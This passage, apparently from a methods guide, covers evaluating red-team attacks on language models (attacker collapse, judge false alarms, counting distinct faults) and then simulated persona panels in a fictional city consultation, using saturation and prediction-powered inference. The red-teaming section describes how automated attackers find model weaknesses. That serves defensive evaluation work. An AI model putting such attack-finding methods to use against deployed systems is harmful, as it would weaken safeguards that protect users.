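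Wallace and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained an attacker against a single model. Training it against many models, each resistant to different attacks, pushed it toward each one's particular weaknesses.

A success rate cannot show this narrowing. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported a success rate but only 11 measured the diversity of the attacks.

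### False alarms and missed harms

Some apparent successes are mistakes by the judge, and repeating a request produces more of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a hundred harmless answers to one request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the judge checked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model judged the answers, and about 42% when people reviewed them informally.

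Wan and colleagues found a similar problem with 520 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One automated judge counted about 10 as harmful and another about 40, while a human annotator counted 26. The annotator rejected 34 of the roughly 40 that the second judge had flagged, and most of those 34 were refusals that mentioned something dangerous, such as a bomb.

A judge can also miss a real harm. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible. If the judge never recognises one kind of harm, the effective *p* for that fault is zero, even when the prompts regularly trigger it. Using the same model as attacker, target and judge, as in the 2025 persona study, adds the risk that all three share a blind spot.

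Stereotyped personas make this worse. One participant in the study of 11 professionals said that most of the generated prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. A panel of such personas may test whether a model repeats a well-known slur but never ask an everyday question that leads the model to give a person with a disability dangerous advice. Someone with that disability could notice both that the question was missing and that the answer was dangerous.

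In the follow-up, Deng and colleagues recommend describing a persona's circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, instead of supposed group traits. For high-stakes subjects, they recommend that people with relevant experience review the personas or help write them. Those people should also help judge the answers.

### Counting distinct faults

A useful working rule is that two successes reveal the same fault if one narrow repair would stop both. A builder who can change the system can count faults in this way:

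1. Have people read the apparent successes and discard false alarms. If there are thousands, start with a random sample.
2. Run each confirmed prompt again, perhaps 20 times, to see how reliably it works.
3. Remove one element at a time, such as the persona, the setting or the style. If the harmful answer still appears at about the same rate without the persona, the persona was not necessary.
4. Group the successes by the kind of harm and by the elements they needed.
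5. Repair the cause of one group, then run every successful prompt again, several times each. Prompts from other groups that stop working probably share that cause, while prompts in the group that still work point to another fault.
6. Check that the system still answers ordinary requests. A system that refuses everything would make all the faults look like one.

The fifth step works only if the repair is narrow. After broad training that included GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out set, and up to 89% in one. That is good for safety, but it does not show how many separate weaknesses the training removed.

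A builder who cannot change the system can run the successful prompts on other models. Prompts that succeed and fail on the same models are more likely to share a cause, though this is weaker evidence than a repair. Wallace and colleagues tried attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found against each of nine models on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that they relied on different weaknesses.

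Counting distinct faults instead of successes can reverse a comparison between panels. Suppose two panels each make 2,000 attempts. The first has 560 successes from three faults, and the second has 40 from eight. The first has 14 times the success rate, but the second finds more faults for the developers to fix. If most of those eight faults were each found by only one persona, others probably remain, for the same reason that opinions seen only once suggest unseen ones.

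The report should also give the number of attempts, the personas that found nothing, and what the same number of attempts found without personas. It should rate the severity of each fault, because a count gives an offensive joke the same weight as usable instructions for a weapon.

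## Setting the panel size: a worked example

A council in a fictional city is considering a charge for driving into the centre and wants to know the range of residents' positions on the plan. All the city's figures are invented.

The council's researchers interview a random sample of 150 residents and sort what they say into 24 positions. One is that the charge is fair because drivers cause the pollution. Another is that it is unfair to night workers, who have no bus home.

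With these interviews done, the council does not need a simulated panel for this question. It uses the question to test one, because it will face many other questions and cannot afford 150 interviews for each. The 24 positions serve as the human reference set.

### Coverage at each step

The researchers start with five personas on Model A and keep doubling the panel until it has 80. They then have Model B, from another developer, answer as 20 personas. Finally, they interview 30 residents who were not in the first sample. A simulated answer costs $5, nearly all of which pays someone to read and sort it. An interview costs $100.

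| Step | Answers added | Positions covered | Coverage | New positions per added answer | Cost per new position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 5 personas | 5 | 9 | 37.5% | 1.8 | $3 |
| Model A, 10 personas | 5 | 12 | 50.0% | 0.6 | $8 |
| Model A, 20 personas | 10 | 14 | 58.3% | 0.2 | $25 |
| Model A, 40 personas | 20 | 15 | 62.5% | 0.05 | $100 |
| Model A, 80 personas | 40 | 15 | 62.5% | 0 | – |
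| Model B, 20 personas | 20 | 17 | 70.8% | 0.1 | $50 |
| New interviews | 30 | 21 | 87.5% | 0.13 | $750 |

The first five personas cover nine positions because one answer can express several.

At 80 personas, Model A's panel is missing nine positions, including the night workers' objection, but it looks thorough. The last 40 answers add no new positions, and if at least two personas expressed each of the 15 positions found, the Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates both indicate that the list is complete.

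Suppose three of the 150 residents expressed each of the nine positions that the 80 personas missed. Then up to 27 residents, or 18% of the sample, hold a view that the panel left out. A new resident has about a 2% chance of expressing any given one of these positions, so 80 interviews would miss that position about 20% of the time (0.98⁸⁰). On average, 80 interviews would miss about two of the nine.

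In the 30 new interviews, the researchers found four of the seven positions still missing after Model B. They could expect to find about three, since each position had a 45% chance of coming up. Finding a particular one of the remaining three with 95% probability would take about 150 interviews.

The reference set also has gaps. A sample of 150 has a 22% chance of missing a position that 1% of residents hold, so a new interview may reveal a 25th position.

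Interviews gave slightly more new positions per answer than Model B did, but each new position cost 15 times as much, so it makes sense to use the models first and spend the rest of the money on interviews. The last 40 personas cost only $200, so running them did little harm.

### When interview researchers stop

Researchers who conduct interviews have long faced the same decision. They usually stop when further interviews bring little or nothing new, a rule called saturation. The sociologists Glaser and Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 for building theories from interviews, and other researchers later applied it to lists of themes.

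For decades there was little evidence about how many interviews the rule requires. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, tested the rule on 60 interviews with sex workers in Ghana and Nigeria. The interviews covered how the women talked about sex and how honestly people answer researchers' questions about it. Analysts read the transcripts six at a time and created a code, or label, for each new theme.

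| Interviews | New codes | Share of all 114 codes found so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (Ghana) | 80 | 70% |
| 7–12 (Ghana) | 20 | 88% |
| 13–18 (Ghana) | 5 | 92% |
| 19–30 (Ghana) | 4 | 96% |
| 31–60 (Nigeria) | 5 | 100% |

Guest and colleagues concluded that saturation had mostly occurred by the twelfth interview. By then the analysts had found 97% of the most common third of the codes, but only 82% to 83% of the others. So a dozen interviews can give a good account of what people often say and still miss many of the rarer views.

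Later tests gave similar numbers. In *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, Hennink and Kaiser (2022) reviewed 23 articles on the subject. Studies that used real data typically reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews or four to eight group discussions. Most of these studies asked narrow questions of people with much in common, such as patients with the same disease.

More varied groups needed more interviews. In a study of water problems in four countries, researchers needed 20 to 40 interviews to find the broad themes that the countries shared. Deeper understanding also took more interviews. In a study of patients in HIV care, nine interviews produced 91% of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand what patients meant by them.

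Guest and colleagues warn that twelve interviews will probably be too few if the group is mixed or the subject is vague. A city's residents are a mixed group, so the council cannot assume twelve interviews would be enough.

Some researchers stop only after two or three interviews in a row produce nothing new, but even that is a weak test. If one interview in five would still reveal a new position, three in a row would reveal nothing 51% of the time (0.8³). A run of 30 is much stronger evidence. If 10% of residents held positions missing from the list, 30 interviews with randomly chosen residents would miss all of those positions only about 4% of the time. Ruling out with similar confidence that 5% of residents hold missing positions takes about 60 interviews.

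### Why repetition is weaker evidence from a model

van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, uses a stricter definition, under which saturation comes when every code in the population has appeared at least once in the sample. When researchers interview people at random, repetition is evidence that this point is near, because anyone in the population could be next. In a simulated panel, the next answer comes from the same model as the last.

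The 40 repetitive answers from Model A could therefore mean that residents hold only 15 positions or that the model can produce only 15. The council can find out which only by using information from outside the model.

Individual model-written answers can add to the impression of completeness, because they can be longer and mention more themes than human ones. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares human and model-written replies to a question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical model-written reply mentioned four themes, and the typical human reply only one. But the model-written replies were much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the human replies. Only 11% of them asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 30% of the human replies.

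Researchers may also treat a surprising answer differently when they know a model wrote it. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), one researcher practising on simulated interviewees noticed an unexpected theme but dismissed it as "AI" instead of exploring it. Others worried that the simulated themes would shape what they expected to hear from real people. The council can reduce both risks by having someone who has not seen the panel's answers sort the interviews.

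A safer rule for the council treats the models and the residents separately:

1. Stop adding personas when doubling the panel brings no new positions. At that point, the current combination of model, prompt and personas has probably run out.
2. Try another model or personas that differ in new ways, and apply the same test.
3. Interview randomly chosen residents, and stop the whole search only after a long run of interviews adds nothing to the combined list.

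The interviewers should ask an open question first and wait until the end to mention any positions that appeared only in the simulated answers. Mentioning them earlier could suggest ideas that people would not have raised themselves.

### Dividing the budget when looking for positions

Suppose the council has $5,000 for its next question. The trial suggests running 40 personas on Model A and 20 on Model B for $300, then spending the remaining $4,700 on 47 interviews. The $300 would otherwise pay for only three more interviews. If the council instead spent the full $5,000 on Model A, it would get 1,000 answers but perhaps still only 15 positions.

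One trial is weak evidence for a general plan, since a model's training data may include much more about road charges than about, say, the future of a local cemetery. The council should repeat the trial when the subject changes substantially.

### Dividing the budget when estimating support

The council may also want to know what share of residents support the charge. It can estimate this by combining real and simulated answers through prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a model's predictions without assuming they are accurate. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies this method to research with simulated participants. People's answers remain the standard, and the model's predictions are extra information that may or may not help.

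In the city, the method works as follows:

1. The council surveys 200 randomly chosen residents, and 46% support the charge.
2. A model predicts each respondent's answer from details such as age and occupation. It predicts 61% support among the 200.
3. The model makes the same kind of prediction for 20,000 other residents, using anonymous census records. It predicts 58% support.
4. The researchers adjust the survey result by the difference between the two predictions, multiplied by a weight λ.

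The estimate is

46% + λ × (58% − 61%)

With λ at 1, the estimate is 43%. The model's 15-point overstatement cancels out if it affects both predictions equally. The remaining three-point gap suggests that the 200 respondents include slightly too many of the kinds of people who favour the charge. With λ at 0, the estimate is the survey result.

Precision depends heavily on the choice of the weight λ. Krsteski and colleagues tested several ways of generating the predictions, each with 100 human answers. When they fixed λ at 1, the estimates were less precise on average than the human answers alone, equivalent to losing 32% to 43% of the respondents. When they chose λ to maximize precision, they gained the equivalent of 1% to 7% more respondents on average.

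The possible gain depends on how well the model predicts differences between people. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give a simple approximation. If the predictions explain a share *R*² of the variation in people's answers, the survey only has to estimate the rest, so *n* respondents become worth about

*n* / (1 − *R*²)

With an *R*² of 0.1, the council's 200 respondents are worth about 222. Doubling their value would take an *R*² of 0.5, far higher than models usually achieve from demographic details.

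The savings so far are small. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, with models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For population averages, using the best language-model predictions was equivalent to adding less than 3% more respondents, compared with 7% to 12% for conventional statistical models trained on earlier survey answers. A language model is therefore most useful for a new question with no earlier answers to learn from.

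In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain from the work on mixed subjects. Adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas made the data as informative as 11,275 human decisions at most, a gain of about 13%. They point out that better models may not increase such gains much, because people's answers are hard to predict and the same person may answer differently on another day.

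The method also cannot make up for a poor survey. If supporters of the charge are more willing to answer than opponents of the same age and occupation, the corrected estimate will still be too high.

Bang and colleagues report much larger gains from averaging the survey result with a model's own estimate, which they count as a fixed number of extra respondents. In recent American polls, surveying 50 people per question and adding an estimate from Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as surveying 81 people.

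Averaging reduces the typical error over many questions, but it pulls the result away from the truth on any question where the model is badly wrong. Such questions matter because the worst tenth accounted for half of the best model's squared error on older surveys. Prediction-powered inference avoids this bias but saves less when the sample is small. The council should prefer it for one contested policy, though averaging may be better for a long list of minor questions with few respondents each.

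### Dividing respondents between questions

If the council has several questions, it should ask real people all of them. In Bang and colleagues' test, putting every question to 50 people and averaging their answers with the model's was equivalent to having 81 respondents per question. Putting half the questions to 100 people and using their answers to help the model predict the rest was equivalent to having only 72.

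The council can put each question to a different number of people. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) show in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* that, if all questions matter equally and cost the same, the best number of respondents for each question is proportional to the square root of the variation the model leaves unexplained. Suppose this variation is 0.24 for the road charge and 0.06 for library opening hours. The square roots are in a two-to-one ratio, so the council should divide 300 answers into 200 about the charge and 100 about the libraries.

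In two tests, with predictions from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this approach matched the precision of an equal split with about 10% to 11% fewer human answers. Most of the saving came from moving respondents between questions, since the correction alone reduced the squared error by only 3.6% and 1.5%. Some of that saving may be possible without a language model, because earlier surveys also show which questions divide people most. The best weight for the model's predictions was zero on 26 of 68 questions in one test and 40 of 133 in the other.

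Measuring the overall result first and including it in the prompt can improve a model's estimates by age group or party. In Bang and colleagues' polls, this made the best model's estimates for a group as accurate as a sample of 163 of its members, up from 27 without it. The council would need to test whether this also works for its own neighbourhoods.

### Warning signs and what to report

Kumagae and Kaneko found that a panel can match every total and still combine answers in unrealistic ways. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) found the same problem in models they had trained to answer each question separately. Comparing pairs of answers reveals it, and other common problems have similarly simple checks.

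| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| More personas bring no new positions | Interview new people and count the positions missing from the panel |
| The panel contains positions that nobody in the reference set expressed | Describe them to new people and ask whether they hold them |
| Models from different developers agree | Calculate their effective number of votes from past surveys |
| The confidence interval is very narrow | Use questions with known answers to choose the number of simulated responses |
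| Every total matches a survey | Compare how often pairs of answers occur together in real and simulated respondents |
| Groups differ sharply | Compare the gaps with those in a real survey |
| Rare and common positions get equal space | Put the real share beside each position, or state that nobody knows it |

Anyone who publishes a panel's results should include enough information for readers to judge them. The council's report could contain the following:

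| Item | Example from the city |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions of Models A and B, with dates, settings and full prompts |
| Personas | 80 for Model A and 20 for Model B, with their full text and the reasons for choosing them |
| Human reference | 150 randomly chosen residents, the interview dates, the response rate and the rules for sorting answers into 24 positions |
| Coverage | 15 of 24 positions with Model A, 17 with both models and 21 after 30 more interviews |
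| Effective number of votes | 1.2 for the two models' estimates of public support, based on 200 past survey questions |
| Known gaps | The seven positions that both models missed, the three still missing after the new interviews, and groups the interviewers could not reach, such as people who speak none of their languages |

The report should describe each missing position in words. A councillor who reads only that the models covered 71% of positions cannot tell whether they covered the night workers' objection.
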